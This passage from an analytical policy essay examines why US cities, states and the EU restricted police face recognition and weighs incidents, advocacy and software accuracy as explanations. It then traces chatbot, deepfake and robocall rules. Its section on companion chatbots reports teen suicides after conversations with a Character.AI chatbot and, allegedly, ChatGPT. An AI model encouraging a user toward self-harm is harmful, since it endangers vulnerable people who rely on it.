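Ting wanted a longer ban but told reporters that he could not get more than three years, "given the interest in the technology by a number of my colleagues". A bill to renew the ban failed by two votes, and by March 2023 police could use the software with body cameras under no state rules. Another member, Lori Wilson, then proposed a new ban. Ting had concluded that no ban could pass and sponsored a bill to allow the software with restrictions.

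Supporters of a permanent ban can win once and then block repeal, as San Francisco's have, but supporters of a temporary ban must win a second majority to extend it. California's campaigners came within two votes of doing so, and the state's ban expired.

The same mechanism worked in the other direction in Virginia, where the 2022 law that allowed police to use face recognition, with its 98% rule, expired on 1 July 2026. The Code of Virginia now shows the 2021 ban in force again for campus police. The 2021 and 2022 acts treated local police the same way as campus police, so the ban presumably covers them too. Surovell had expected the state to re-examine the law in 2025 using data on police searches, but there were no searches to analyse, and the state's report made no recommendations. The restriction returned because of an expiry date legislators had set four years earlier, even though the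 software was more accurate than ever.

### The federal moratorium bills

Congress never passed a restriction of its own. Members introduced the Facial Recognition and Biometric Technology Moratorium Act in 2020, 2021 and 2023. The 2021 version would have stopped federal agencies, including the FBI and the immigration services, from using face recognition on US residents and travellers. It would also have withheld some federal money from states and cities that used the technology.

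EFF listed eight of the bill's sponsors, including Ed Markey, Bernie Sanders and Ayanna Pressley. None of the eight was a Republican, despite the agreement between the parties at the House hearing of May 2019. The bills count as policy attention, but they took fairly little effort, since the same members could reintroduce much the same text every two years.

### Why the wrongful arrests kept coming

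In 2024 the ACLU knew of at least seven wrongful arrests in the United States that followed a false face match. On 10 June 2026 the ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026) put the number at 15, across ten states.

These figures show when cases became public, which may be years after the arrest. The arrests in the 14 cases that Yu and Wessler name are spread quite evenly, with two in 2019, one in 2020, two in each year from 2021 to 2024, and three in 2025. Nijeer Parks, the first of the 14, was arrested in New Jersey in February 2019, three months before San Francisco's vote, but campaigners at the time of the vote could not name a single such case. Kimberlee Williams of Oklahoma spent six months in jail from June 2021 on Maryland warrants, and her case became the fourteenth on the list only in 2026. More arrests from 2024 and 2025 may therefore come to light.

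These dates give no sign that better software is ending the problem. Wider use could be cancelling out the gains, but nobody knows how many searches American police run. Accurate software is also likely to keep producing such cases, because a good algorithm still returns the closest lookalike when the criminal isn't in the database, and a larger database is likely to contain a closer one. Police then put that lookalike in a photo lineup among people who resemble the criminal less. Yu and Wessler count at least seven wrongful arrests in which this happened.

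Robert Dillon's case followed this pattern. In August 2024 police in Florida arrested him on suspicion of trying to lure a child at a restaurant more than 300 miles from his home. A sheriff's employee had run a face recognition search on grainy surveillance pictures, and a restaurant worker had picked Dillon's photograph from a lineup. According to the ACLU, police did not tell the court that a worker had called the suspect a regular, or that a search of licence-plate readers had found no trace of Dillon's car nearby.

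The match came from the Pinellas County sheriff's system, which Georgetown researchers had criticised in 2016. By 2022 it held 38 million face photographs, and 263 local police departments had access to it.

Kimberlee Williams and Dillon are white, while most of the people known to have been wrongly arrested are Black. Biometric Update wrote that such cases could weaken the argument that the software is biased but still make policymakers angrier.

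The legal response has mostly regulated what police do after a match. Indiana, which is not among the ten states where the ACLU knows of a wrongful arrest, has passed a law with a protection like the one in Detroit's settlement with Robert Williams. Such rules work however accurate the software is, and they restrict police much less than a ban would.

### Live searches in the European Union and Britain

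The European Union restricted one use of face recognition in all its member states. In April 2021 the European Commission proposed its AI Act, which later came to include rules for general-purpose models. The proposal would have banned police from using "real-time remote biometric identification" in public places, meaning cameras that compare people with a watchlist as they walk past, but with exceptions. The EU's data protection authorities asked for a complete ban that June, and the European Parliament voted for one in June 2023. National governments wanted to keep the exceptions, and the final deal in December 2023 kept them. The ban took effect on 2 February 2025.

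Police may still scan crowds for three purposes:

- to look for missing people and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation
- to prevent a specific and imminent threat to life, or a terrorist attack
- to find suspects in listed serious crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years

Police need advance approval from a court or an independent authority, except in emergencies, when they must ask within 24 hours. They also need a national law that permits such searches, so the searches are completely banned in any country that doesn't pass one. A separate clause bans building face databases by indiscriminately copying pictures from the internet or security cameras, which is how Clearview built its own.

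According to the act's preamble, these limits are needed because live scanning affects many people whom nobody suspects, can create a feeling of constant surveillance, and may discourage people from joining a protest. Errors can also discriminate, and officers who act on an alert within seconds have little chance to check it. Only these last two reasons depend on the software's error rate. The exceptions depend on the purpose of the search, so better scores in NIST's tests would not widen them. The use that legislators banned had improved more slowly in those tests because a live camera needs a strict threshold to avoid constant false alarms.

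Opponents of the limits argued that police would lose a way to find dangerous people, the same argument that persuaded New Orleans. Supporters of a complete ban replied that once a city has installed cameras for the exceptions, it can easily use them for anything else.

Britain, which has left the EU, has taken a different route. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had used live face recognition unlawfully, partly because its rules left officers too much freedom to decide whom to look for and where. The force had also not done enough to check the software for bias. It rewrote its rules and continued using the technology. In December 2025 the Home Office, which had said it wanted forces to use face recognition more, opened a consultation on a dedicated law for its use by police.

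### Immigration agents and protesters

The largest recent expansion of face recognition in the United States has been federal. Biometric Update reports that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) agents use a phone app called Mobile Fortify to identify people they suspect of immigration offences and, increasingly, protesters. It has also reported that ICE and the FBI now use face recognition in investigations of domestic protests. Mobile Fortify's face recognition comes from NEC, whose algorithms have been among the most accurate in NIST's tests since at least 2010.

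At the 2012 Senate hearing, Al Franken had raised with the FBI the possibility that face recognition would be used to identify protesters. The moratorium bills would have covered every agency now accused of doing this. A protester whom the software identifies correctly has more reason to worry about being identified than about a false match.

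## Testing the three explanations on the face recognition record

New Jersey's order against Clearview fits the incident explanation, San Francisco's ban fits advocacy, and Virginia's 98% rule fits capability. The table below lists the main events so that each explanation can be tested against all of them. Miss rates from 2013 onwards are for database searches, with no threshold unless the entry mentions one.

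| Period | Capability | Public incident | Advocacy | Attention | Enactment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001–08 | One-to-one misses fall from 20% to 2.6% (2002–06) | Super Bowl scan in Tampa; September 11; Pay By Touch bankruptcy | ACLU letter to Tampa | NIST report to Congress, 2002 | USA PATRIOT Act, 2001; Illinois consent law, 2008 |
| 2009–15 | Misses at 4.1% (2013–14) | Baltimore police search for protesters, 2015 | EFF at the Senate hearing | Senate hearing, 2012; GAO report, 2015 | Texas consent rule, by 2012 |
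| 2016–18 | Misses at 0.23% (2018) | No well-known wrongful arrest | ACLU model law and Georgetown report, 2016; *Gender Shades* and Congress test, 2018 | GAO report, 2016; House hearing, 2017 | Local surveillance-oversight laws |
| 2019 | NIST study of errors by race, sex and age | Sri Lanka misidentifies a student | 25 groups back San Francisco's ban; Massachusetts campaign starts | House hearings, May and June | Bans in San Francisco, Somerville, Oakland, Berkeley and Brookline |
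| 2020 | Clearview's three billion images | Clearview exposed; Floyd's murder; Williams's arrest reported | Pressure on Amazon | House hearing; federal moratorium bill | New Jersey order; bans in Boston, Portland and New Orleans |
| 2021–22 | Misses at about 0.1% (2021) | Capitol riot, 2021 | Minneapolis coalition | Moratorium bill again; EU proposal | Bans in Minneapolis and Virginia, 2021; Virginia and New Orleans loosen theirs, 2022 |
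| 2023–26 | Misses of 0.10–0.15% at a strict threshold (2024) | Known wrongful arrests reach 15 | Williams settlement, 2024 | British consultation, 2025 | Anchorage ban, 2023; EU limits, 2025; Virginia's permission expires, 2026 |

### Timing: almost any vote follows an incident

Going by dates alone, the incident explanation looks very strong. All five of these votes came within 90 days of a widely reported incident.

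| Vote | Incident in the previous 90 days | Already under way |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco, 14 May 2019 | Sri Lanka misidentifies a student, about three weeks before | City review since 2014 |
| Somerville, 27 June 2019 | The same, about two months before | ACLU campaign |
| Boston, 24 June 2020 | George Floyd's murder, 30 days before | Ordinance introduced on 6 May |
| Portland, 9 September 2020 | Robert Williams's arrest reported, 77 days before | Discussions since 2019 |
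| Minneapolis, 12 February 2021 | Capitol riot, 37 days before | Coalition formed months earlier |

None of these incidents started the process that led to the vote. In Minneapolis, applying the 90-day rule even points to the wrong one. Vice reported that campaigners there decided to "laser-focus" on banning face recognition after Floyd's murder and won the vote after months of work. The murder came 263 days before the vote, so it falls outside the 90 days, while the riot of 6 January 2021, when Donald Trump's supporters forced their way into the US Capitol, falls within them. If anything, the riot made the software more popular. Within hours, amateur and professional sleuths were searching online videos to identify rioters, according to The Markup's *Police Say They Can Use Facial Recognition, Despite Bans* (2021).

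The rule is easy to satisfy by chance. If notable incidents happen at random, four times a year on average, then the average 90-day period contains about one. The chance that such a period contains none is e^-1, or about 37%, so the chance that it contains at least one is about 63%. We should therefore expect 12 or 13 of 20 randomly chosen dates to fall within 90 days after an incident.

If 15 of 20 bans followed an incident, that would be only two or three more than chance predicts. A result at least that high would turn up about one time in five even if incidents had no effect on bans. Eighteen out of 20 would happen by chance less than 1% of the time.

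The answer also depends heavily on what counts as notable and how far back one looks.

| Notable incidents per year | Chance of one in the previous 30 days | Chance of one in the previous 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 22% |
| 4 | 28% | 63% |
| 12 | 63% | 95% |

If every news story about a false match counts as an incident, nearly every ban followed one. The five votes above all fit this pattern because the definition of an incident is very loose. It includes a mistake in Sri Lanka, a killing in which face recognition played no part, and a riot after which people praised the software.

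The 20 bans are also not independent evidence. Oakland's council copied San Francisco's clause about two months after the first vote, and Boston's ordinance cited the other Massachusetts towns. When several places vote in one season, a single incident can precede all of their votes, so the 15 out of 20 might be no stronger evidence than 7 or 8 out of 10.

The test would be much more informative with comparison dates. For each ban, a researcher could take meetings of the same council at which nobody voted on face recognition, say in the same month of the two previous years, and count incidents in the 90 days before each meeting. If 15 of 20 bans followed an incident, the incident explanation would gain very little support if 12 of 20 comparison dates did too, but a great deal if only five did. The researcher should also count back from the day the bill was introduced, because a final vote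 comes late in the process. Boston would then no longer count as a success for the incident explanation, because its bill was introduced on 6 May 2020 and none of the incidents in the main table falls in the 90 days before that.

Advocacy fits the timing of the bans even better, but that fit is even weaker evidence that it caused them. The ACLU's campaign has been running since September 2016, so it was under way both when cities passed later bans and when no city was passing one. Capability has the same problem, because the software was improving almost throughout. Telling the explanations apart requires a factor that varied between cities.

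### Incidents that led nowhere, and incidents nobody heard about

A fair test must also count incidents that produced no ban, such as Tampa's Super Bowl scan and Detroit's wrongful arrests. Detroit police had been using face recognition with Project Green Light, a camera network, since 2017, under a contract signed without council approval. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026) describes Detroit as a case in which officials heard years of public testimony and renewed the contract anyway.

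Even in Detroit there was some response, though. The council also introduced an ordinance requiring community input before the city bought surveillance technology. The activist Tawana Petty objected that it let the police define the "exigent circumstances" in which they could act before getting that input. Whether Detroit counts as no response or as a success for the campaign therefore depends on whether a researcher records only bans or any rule at all.

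Advocacy can also bring incidents to public attention. The ACLU keeps the best-known list of wrongful arrests, sues on behalf of some of the victims, and ran the 2018 test on members of Congress. Some arrests, such as Nijeer Parks's, became known only after the first bans. As a campaign grows, it finds more cases and wins more votes. Known incidents and bans would then rise together even if no incident changed a councillor's mind.

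The AI Incident Database, a volunteer collection, held 1,200 incidents by October 2025, but its counts can mislead. According to *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the number of entries depends on how often the systems cause harm, how many people use them, and how likely anyone is to report the harm. The database relies on media reports, so it misses minor events and gives too much weight to famous ones.

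Abraham and her co-authors tested their methods on self-driving cars because California makes companies report collisions and miles driven, which can be used to check the media record. Face recognition has no equivalent of the mileage figures. The 75 incidents in their study took an average of 170 days to be reported. Williams's arrest took 167 days to reach the press, a delay long enough that an arrest made before a vote could become public after it.

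The people who run these databases can also make news. Early in 2026 the AI Incident Database published a blog post calling deepfake fraud "a default business model", and four days later the Guardian reported the finding as a study.

The other large collection, the OECD's incident monitor, used software to pick incidents out of a feed of over 150,000 English-language news articles a day until November 2024. In a test, about 89% of the items the software flagged were real incidents, and it found about 90% of the real ones. But the test set held 245 real incidents and only 94 similar items that were not incidents. Real incidents are a tiny share of the daily news, so a larger share of the flags was probably false in practice. The software also could not find wrongful arrests that no newspaper covered.

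### Place: why the Bay Area and Massachusetts?

Bans clustered in a few places, although the software and the national news were the same everywhere. Vice counted Minneapolis as the 16th American city with a ban. The Tenth Amendment Center's list at the time included three bans in the San Francisco Bay Area and seven in Massachusetts, a state with about 2% of the country's people.

Existing surveillance laws in the Bay Area made a ban easy to add, as in Oakland. The Appeal reported that Santa Clara County passed the first surveillance-oversight law in 2016. Fortune (2019) reported that by May 2019 six Northern California municipalities besides San Francisco had recently tightened their rules on surveillance technology.

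Still, places with an oversight law often did not ban face recognition. *Garbage In, Gospel Out*, published by NACDL, an association of criminal defence lawyers, describes the surveillance laws of 19 places. It records a ban on face recognition in five of them, and two others, Somerville and Madison, Wisconsin, also passed bans. That leaves 12 without one, including Seattle, Davis and Palo Alto, which are not conservative cities.

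Oversight laws do not explain the Massachusetts bans either. Boston, Springfield, Brookline, Northampton and Easthampton all banned face recognition, and none of them is among the 19 with oversight laws. They shared a statewide ACLU campaign and could cite their neighbours' bans. Left-wing politics is part of the explanation, but The Christian Science Monitor's *Why some cities and states ban facial recognition technology* presented Springfield as a city outside the usual centres of liberal activism. Most of its residents are Latino or Black, and lawsuits over police misconduct had cost it millions of dollars. Springfield's police, like San Francisco's and Boston's, were not using the software and had no plans to.

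The places where campaigns failed are at least as informative. At the end of 2018 the ACLU of Massachusetts counted oversight laws in 12 jurisdictions and local campaigns in more than thirty cities. Even if all 12 were among the thirty, about 60% of campaigns had not yet won.

*Four Obstacles to Local Surveillance Ordinances* (Fidler and Liu, 2020) examines five cities where such ordinances had stalled: St. Louis, Northampton, Ann Arbor, Hartford and Miami Beach. Police opposed the ordinance in four of them, and mayors with a veto objected in three. In Miami Beach, the police sent the council a memo against the proposal in July 2017, and the proposal never appeared on the agenda again. In four of the cities, the debate became mostly about surveillance cameras, which residents tended to like.

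Fidler and Liu studied five failures without a matching analysis of the successes, so their work can only suggest causes. They say that they did not check police attitudes in the 14 places that passed laws. Complaints of government overreach, one of the obstacles they identify, clearly occur in both groups. Opponents made them in all five cities, but so did the mayor of Lawrence, Massachusetts, where the council overrode his veto. Northampton is the most useful of the five cases because its mayor vetoed an ordinance on cameras in 2017, but the city later banned face recognition. The politics and the state ACLU were much the same both times, but the first measure covered cameras that people wanted, while the second covered software that few would miss.

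So the place test supports the advocacy explanation, but only where the police had little to lose. However, campaigners choose where to campaign, and if the ACLU focused on cities that were likely to agree, some of those cities might have acted with much less help.

Nobody seems to have published a statistical study of why some cities adopted bans and others did not. *Facing the Facts* (Taliaferro, 2025) compares Massachusetts cities using econometric methods, but it studies crime rather than the politics of adoption. A proper study would need to include every American city above a certain size, even those where nobody proposed a ban, and record whether the police used the software, whether the ACLU had a campaign there, and how residents voted. Police use would be the hardest to record, since many departments did not disclose it.

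### Stated reasons: the same sentences in different laws

If incidents drove the bans, the ordinances should mention them. Boston's ordinance, passed during the protests, mentions no incidents. New Jersey's order against Clearview is the main exception.

The texts contain a lot of evidence of advocacy, including in their wording. San Francisco's main finding, on the danger to civil rights, is almost word for word the opening finding of the ACLU of Northern California's *Model Legislation for a Ban on Facial Recognition (or Other Surveillance Technology)*, which has blank spaces for the city's name. The model is undated, so San Francisco's text may have come first. In Massachusetts, the Somerville City Council wrote that the software was far less accurate on "women, young people, and people of color", and a statewide bill quoted by The Harvard Crimson contained the same criticism about "women,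 young people, and dark skinned people".

Researchers at the ACLU and Brown University have measured this kind of borrowing in later AI legislation. *Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy* (Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues, 2026) compared the text of 1,804 state and federal bills introduced between January 2023 and April 2025 with model bills written by interest groups. The Senate's AI Civil Rights Act of 2024 was very similar to a model from the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, and a handful of other bills each year resembled it. Bills similar to a model from Workday, which sells software for managing staff, were much rarer in 2025 than in 2024.

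The same method would work on city ordinances and would give a numerical measure of advocacy. It would miss campaigners who win without supplying any text. It also cannot show whether a council passed a bill because of the supplied wording or would have acted anyway and used that wording to save drafting work.

The other common reason is accuracy, and it is always a complaint. Ricardo Arroyo, who sponsored Boston's ban, called the software wildly inaccurate for people of colour. WBUR's *Boston Bans Use Of Facial Recognition Technology* supported his claim with the 35% error rate from *Gender Shades*, which tested software that guesses gender. In April 2023 Anchorage, Alaska's largest city, adopted a near-total ban on government use. Joey Sweet, an assembly member who voted for it, said "Facial recognition technology doesn't work," according to Biometric Update's *The politics of facial recognition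 in the US still swings like pendulum*. By then the best algorithms almost always put the right face first in mugshot searches.

Sweet may have been thinking of bad photographs or careless police work, and the complaint would be fair about those. But the remark suggests that published error rates reach local politicians slowly, if at all, and that the worst figure is the one they remember. Legislators did respond to capability, but they relied on what they believed the software could do, not on NIST's test results.

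Some supporters of restrictions had concerns that lower error rates would not resolve. Cynthia Creem, the Massachusetts senator behind the proposed state moratorium, told NPR (2019) that she was concerned about racial bias, which better software might fix, but she also complained that "we don't even know how those pictures are being used".

### Direction: restriction first, then permission

Face recognition software kept improving after 2018, but bans multiplied only until 2021 and then nearly stopped. Biometric Update's *US cities weigh value of facial recognition for police* counted roughly 18 cities with bans by the end of 2020, five more in 2021, and none in 2022 or 2023. The figure for 2022 and 2023 is wrong, because the same outlet had covered Anchorage's ban, but the trend is clear enough.

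Steady capability gains cannot by themselves explain why policy attention rose and then fell. The capability explanation could still hold if progress frightened people at first and reassured them later, but the reasons politicians gave do not support this very well. Of the relaxations in Virginia, New Orleans and California, only Virginia's came with an argument about better software.

In New Orleans, improvements in the software seem to have played little part in either side's arguments. Coda Story reported that Lesli Harris, who opposed the change, told its supporters that they had "no data" showing that face recognition led to arrests. NIST's tables could not have provided that data, because they measure whether software finds a face, not whether police then solve a crime.

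The tightening measures do not follow accuracy either, since no change in error rates prompted the European Union's limits, Detroit's settlement or the return of Virginia's ban. Better software does seem to have changed the kind of rule legislators propose. In 2023 Ann Arbor, one of the cities where an oversight ordinance had stalled, was preparing to vote on a rule against using a match as the sole or main evidence in a prosecution. Such a rule accepts that police will use the software. It may also reflect the wrongful arrests that had by then resulted from officers trusting a match.

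Incidents can also push policy for or against face recognition. The Capitol riot gave police and the public a popular reason to run face searches. The Markup reported that police in cities with bans believed they had found loopholes, so counting bans overstates how far policy had moved against the technology, even when the bans were at their peak.

### What studies of the wider AI agenda add

Several political scientists have tested parts of these explanations on AI policy in general. In *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses* (2023), Daniel Schiff of Purdue University examined 63 documents, about 2,300 pages, that the US federal government had listed as its key AI strategy papers from 2016 to 2020. Schiff labelled each relevant paragraph by the problems, solutions and events it mentioned.

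Forty of the 63 documents mentioned at least one event that Schiff calls traditional, such as a technical advance, a military development or an industry's adoption of AI. Only ten mentioned a scandal, disaster or protest. Traditional events made up nearly 96% of all the events discussed. Biased face recognition and wrongful arrests hardly appeared, although 57 documents discussed ethics somewhere. Innovation was the most frequent theme in 40 documents and ethics in 12.

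This is the best evidence that harmful incidents had little influence on the federal agenda in those years. It also partly supports the capability explanation, because officials did write about technical advances. But they mostly saw those advances as opportunities, and the traditional category mixes advances with trade and military rivalry. One person did all the labelling. Nearly all the documents came from the executive branch, so the study cannot show what moved Congress, and the first wrongful arrest became public only in the last six months of the period.

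The second study, Schiff (2024), *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, is about Congress. Schiff collected 4.9 million public Twitter messages with the hashtag #AI between 2017 and 2019, 1,477 messages about AI from members of Congress, and 5,773 New York Times articles. Schiff then compared the weekly totals, using models that account for how each series depends on its own past values.

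In a week when the public posted one standard deviation more messages than usual, a fairly large rise, members of Congress posted about 22% more about AI. The reverse effect was only about 2%. For messages about ethics alone, Schiff found a weaker link from the public to Congress, at 13%, which could easily have been chance. The link held up for messages about innovation. Yet over the three years, ethics rose from almost nothing to about half of Congress's AI messages, but only from 5 or 6% to 8% of the public's.

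Something other than the general public must have produced that rise. Campaigners and researchers are obvious candidates, since the period includes *Gender Shades* and the ACLU's Congress test, but the study does not measure the activity of either group. It also leaves out incidents, which could prompt the public and Congress to post in the same week and so create a correlation even if neither influenced the other. In addition, people who use the hashtag #AI are an unrepresentative sample of the public.

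Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation*, found 181 state AI bills from 2018 to 2022, of which 27 became law. They estimated that a state was less likely to adopt an AI law in a given year when unemployment and inflation were higher. States with larger economies and those where Democrats controlled the whole government were somewhat more likely to act, though the evidence for both was weak. Having a neighbour with an AI law made no detectable difference, in contrast to the copying between cities.

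These results are fragile because the model uses 15 variables to explain at most 27 laws. Inflation is a national figure with one value a year, so its apparent effect comes from comparing about six years. None of the 15 variables measures incidents, advocacy or capability, so the study cannot show which of the three mattered.

State attention grew quickly afterwards. In an overview, Virginia Commonwealth University researchers counted nearly 900 state AI bills from 2019 to 2024, of which 142, or about 16%, passed. That share is close to the 15% in the earlier count, so the number of laws grew roughly in proportion to the number of bills.

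Robin Jacobson, Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff tried to find out why some of the early bills succeeded. More than 150 came before state legislatures from 2019 to 2022. For *How New Issues Become Polarized*, they surveyed legislators and closely studied four bills that became law. They invited 7,355 state legislators, and 129 offices in 44 states replied. Of these, 65% thought it better to start regulating AI now than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. With a response rate of about 2%, legislators who cared about AI were probably overrepresented.

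The four laws show how much the presentation of a problem mattered. In Idaho, supporters of a 2019 bill on software that assesses defendants before trial first argued that it might be racially biased. When other members objected, the supporters switched to arguing that nobody could see how it worked, dropped the requirement to show that it was free of bias, and won a unanimous vote. In 2021 Colorado passed a law on insurers' use of AI by a straight party-line vote, after a debate about racial discrimination that set industry groups against civil rights and consumer groups.

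A year later Colorado restricted face recognition, pausing new purchases by police and public schools. Some Republicans who had fought the insurance bill voted for this one. Six academics testified or wrote in support, and only two witnesses opposed it, one of them from the Security Industry Association. The insurance bill had no academic witnesses. Jacobson and her co-authors think that expert witnesses helped keep support bipartisan, though a pause on police purchases also threatened far fewer businesses than a rule for every insurer in the state. They studied only bills that passed, so they cannot show how often the same approach failed.

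## Chatbots, deepfakes and compute thresholds, 2022 to 2025

Nearly all the state bills that Jacobson and her co-authors studied came before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Over the next three years, governments in the United States and Europe made some AI rules in response to harm to people whom legislators could name or invite to testify, such as schoolgirls whose classmates had made fake nude pictures of them. Other rules dealt with disasters that had not happened, such as an AI model helping someone make a biological weapon.

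Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, wrote that high-profile incidents drove shifts in AI policy. They gave three examples, including a California law that requires bots to identify themselves, but did not test the claim. The rules made after 2022 allow a better test, because only some of them followed an incident.

### The fake Biden call

In late January 2024, thousands of New Hampshire voters received calls in which an imitation of President Joe Biden's voice told them to stay home from the state's primary election. Reuters reported the calls on 22 January. Seventeen days later, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telephone calls, released a ruling that such calls are illegal without the recipient's consent.

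The FCC had done most of its work on voice cloning before the calls. According to *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2024), the commission opened an inquiry on 16 November 2023 and wrote then that voice cloning appeared to fall under an existing ban on "artificial" voices. On 16 January 2024, six days before the Reuters story, 26 state attorneys general urged the commission to confirm this, and no commenter disagreed.

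The ban dates from 1991, so the commission only had to confirm that cloned voices count as artificial and did not need a vote in Congress. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *FCC Declares AI Robocalls Subject to Federal Telemarketing Regulation* (2024), thought the chairwoman's proposal, which came about a week after the calls, was a response to both the calls and the attorneys general. That seems right. The ruling mentions New Hampshire only in a footnote and adopts the reading the commission had suggested in November, so the calls probably sped up the decision without changing it.

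### The Take It Down Act

In October 2023 Elliston Berry of Texas, who was 14, and Francesca Mani of New Jersey, who was 15, each learned that classmates had used AI software to make fake nude pictures of them. Chow (2025) reported in *Inside the First Major U.S. Bill Tackling AI Harms—and Deepfake Abuse* that Berry's mother contacted the office of Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, whose staff drafted a bill on deepfake abuse. Cruz introduced it on 18 June 2024, and the National Center on Sexual Exploitation backed it the same day (NCOSE, 2024). Eight days later both girls testified at a hearing he held in Dallas.

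Berry told the hearing that it had taken eight and a half months to get the pictures off Snapchat. Her mother said the company had not responded to a warrant from the sheriff's department and had removed the pictures only after Cruz's office reached the company (Senate Commerce Committee, *Revenge Porn Victims, Experts Share Powerful Testimony During Hearing in Dallas*). The act requires websites and apps to remove an intimate picture within 48 hours of a request from the person it shows. It also makes publishing such pictures without consent a crime, whether they are real or made with AI.

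A victim's mother went to the senator whose staff wrote the text, so the evidence that this harm led to this law does not depend on dates, as it did for most of the face recognition bans. Still, people had suffered this kind of abuse before. Stefan Turkheimer of RAINN, which works against sexual violence, told the Dallas hearing about a Navy captain who had put a former partner's intimate photographs on a fake Facebook profile. Facebook had left them up despite 400 requests to remove them.

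States had been passing laws against sharing intimate images without consent for 12 years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), while Congress had only given victims a right to sue, which it did in 2022. MultiState's *Congress Follows the States in Criminalizing Sexual Deepfakes* reports that many states had already made publishing sexual deepfakes a crime, but fewer required platforms to remove them. By 2023 a teenager with an app could make a fake nude of any classmate who had posted a photograph. Better software mattered because it created a new group of victims, and legislators did not need test scores to recognize the harm.

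The bill still nearly failed. Lawmakers put it into a spending deal in December 2024, but the deal collapsed after Elon Musk and Donald Trump urged Congress to reject it. Cruz then became chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, and his office persuaded Snapchat and Meta to support the bill. Sunny Gandhi of Encode, an AI advocacy group, told Chow that companies accepted it partly because it did not change Section 230, the law that protects websites from lawsuits over what their users post.

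Encode and another group, ARI, had gathered more than 7,500 petitions for the TAKE IT DOWN Act and a related bill, according to ARI's *Senate Passes TAKE IT DOWN Act*. In March 2025 Melania Trump held an event for the Act, which Cruz's spokesperson called crucial to getting time for a House vote. Twelve organisations warned that the Act's removal rule could suppress lawful speech, but the House passed it by 409 votes to 2 on 28 April. The president signed it on 19 May.

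### Companion chatbots

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide on 28 February 2024 after months of conversation with a chatbot on Character.AI, a service that lets users talk to invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October. Axios' *Florida mom sues Character.AI over her teen son's death* (2024) was among the first reports of the lawsuit.

California state senator Steve Padilla introduced SB 243, a bill on companion chatbots, on 30 January 2025. In the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Companion chatbots* (2025), Padilla cites the death of a Florida teenager as the case that made the danger to children evident. The committee describes the bill as author-sponsored, meaning that no outside group had formally proposed it. Psychiatrists and paediatricians supported it. Industry groups and EFF, which had campaigned for bans on face recognition,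 opposed it.

Garcia testified for the bill at several hearings. In August, Senator Steve Padilla wrote to every member of the legislature about Adam Raine, a Californian teenager whom ChatGPT had allegedly encouraged to end his life. The bill was then seven months old, so Raine's case cannot have started it but may have helped it pass. The Assembly approved the bill 59 to 1 on 10 September and the Senate 33 to 3 the next day, according to *First-in-the-Nation AI Chatbot Safeguards Signed into Law*, from Padilla's office. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 13 October.

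The law requires companies to publish and follow a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and, every three hours, to remind users they know to be minors to take a break. People injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000. Legislators removed an earlier draft's requirement for outside audits, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* (2025). New York had already enacted a companion chatbot law in 2025, without special protections for minors.

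### How long the rules took

The first step in the table is the date when a public body opened an inquiry or a legislator introduced a bill.

| Rule | Harm | First step | Rule adopted | Days from harm to rule | Days from first step to rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCC robocall ruling | Reported 22 January 2024 | 16 November 2023 | 8 February 2024 | 17 | 84 |
| Take It Down Act | 2 October 2023 | 18 June 2024 | 19 May 2025 | 595 | 335 |
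| California's SB 243 | 28 February 2024 | 30 January 2025 | 13 October 2025 | 593 | 256 |

Both statutes became law almost 600 days after the harm. In the case of SB 243, Garcia sued eight months after the harm, and the bill became law 355 days after that. The robocall ruling came much faster because, like New Jersey's order against Clearview, it did not need a legislature's vote.

These lags fit the incident explanation, but they come from three rules chosen because each involved victims, so they cannot show how often harm leads to a rule.

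### ChatGPT as public exposure

ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months. The newsletter The Option Space says its release opened a policy window, which advocates used to promote open letters about AI risk, changes to the European Union's AI Act and new government AI safety institutes. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published a letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. In May the heads of the leading AI companies signed a one-sentence statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer convened nine private forums on AI.

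The main change ChatGPT brought was that anybody could try a text generator free on a web page. OpenAI had offered access to GPT-3, a similar text generator, since 2020, and the model it adapted for ChatGPT had finished training in early 2022. The company had trained that model to hold a conversation, which made it far more useful to ordinary people, but ChatGPT did not bring a measured improvement of the kind NIST published for face recognition. GPT-3 was a big advance by researchers' own measures, yet no comparable wave of hearings followed it.

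ChatGPT is therefore better classed as public exposure, like Acquisti's experiment with student photographs or the ACLU's test on members of Congress, except that millions of people could run the demonstration themselves. Legislators also used demonstrations. On 16 May 2023, at a hearing of the Senate subcommittee that Al Franken had chaired in 2012, Richard Blumenthal opened by playing a recording of an imitation of his voice reading text written by ChatGPT.

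GPT-4, released on 14 March 2023, counts as a capability milestone because OpenAI published its exam scores beside those of the previous model. The pause letter came eight days later and called for a halt to training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Exposure started the wave of attention and a measured gain may have strengthened it, but the two came too close together for their effects to be separated.

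Congress did not turn this attention into a general law on AI, but it did pass many narrower provisions. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Exploring AI legislation in Congress with AGORA* counts 147 AI laws and parts of laws that Congress enacted between January 2020 and March 2025. Annual defence bills contained 111 of them, and military and public safety uses were the most common subject. One provision ordered a trial of AI for planning aircraft refuelling.

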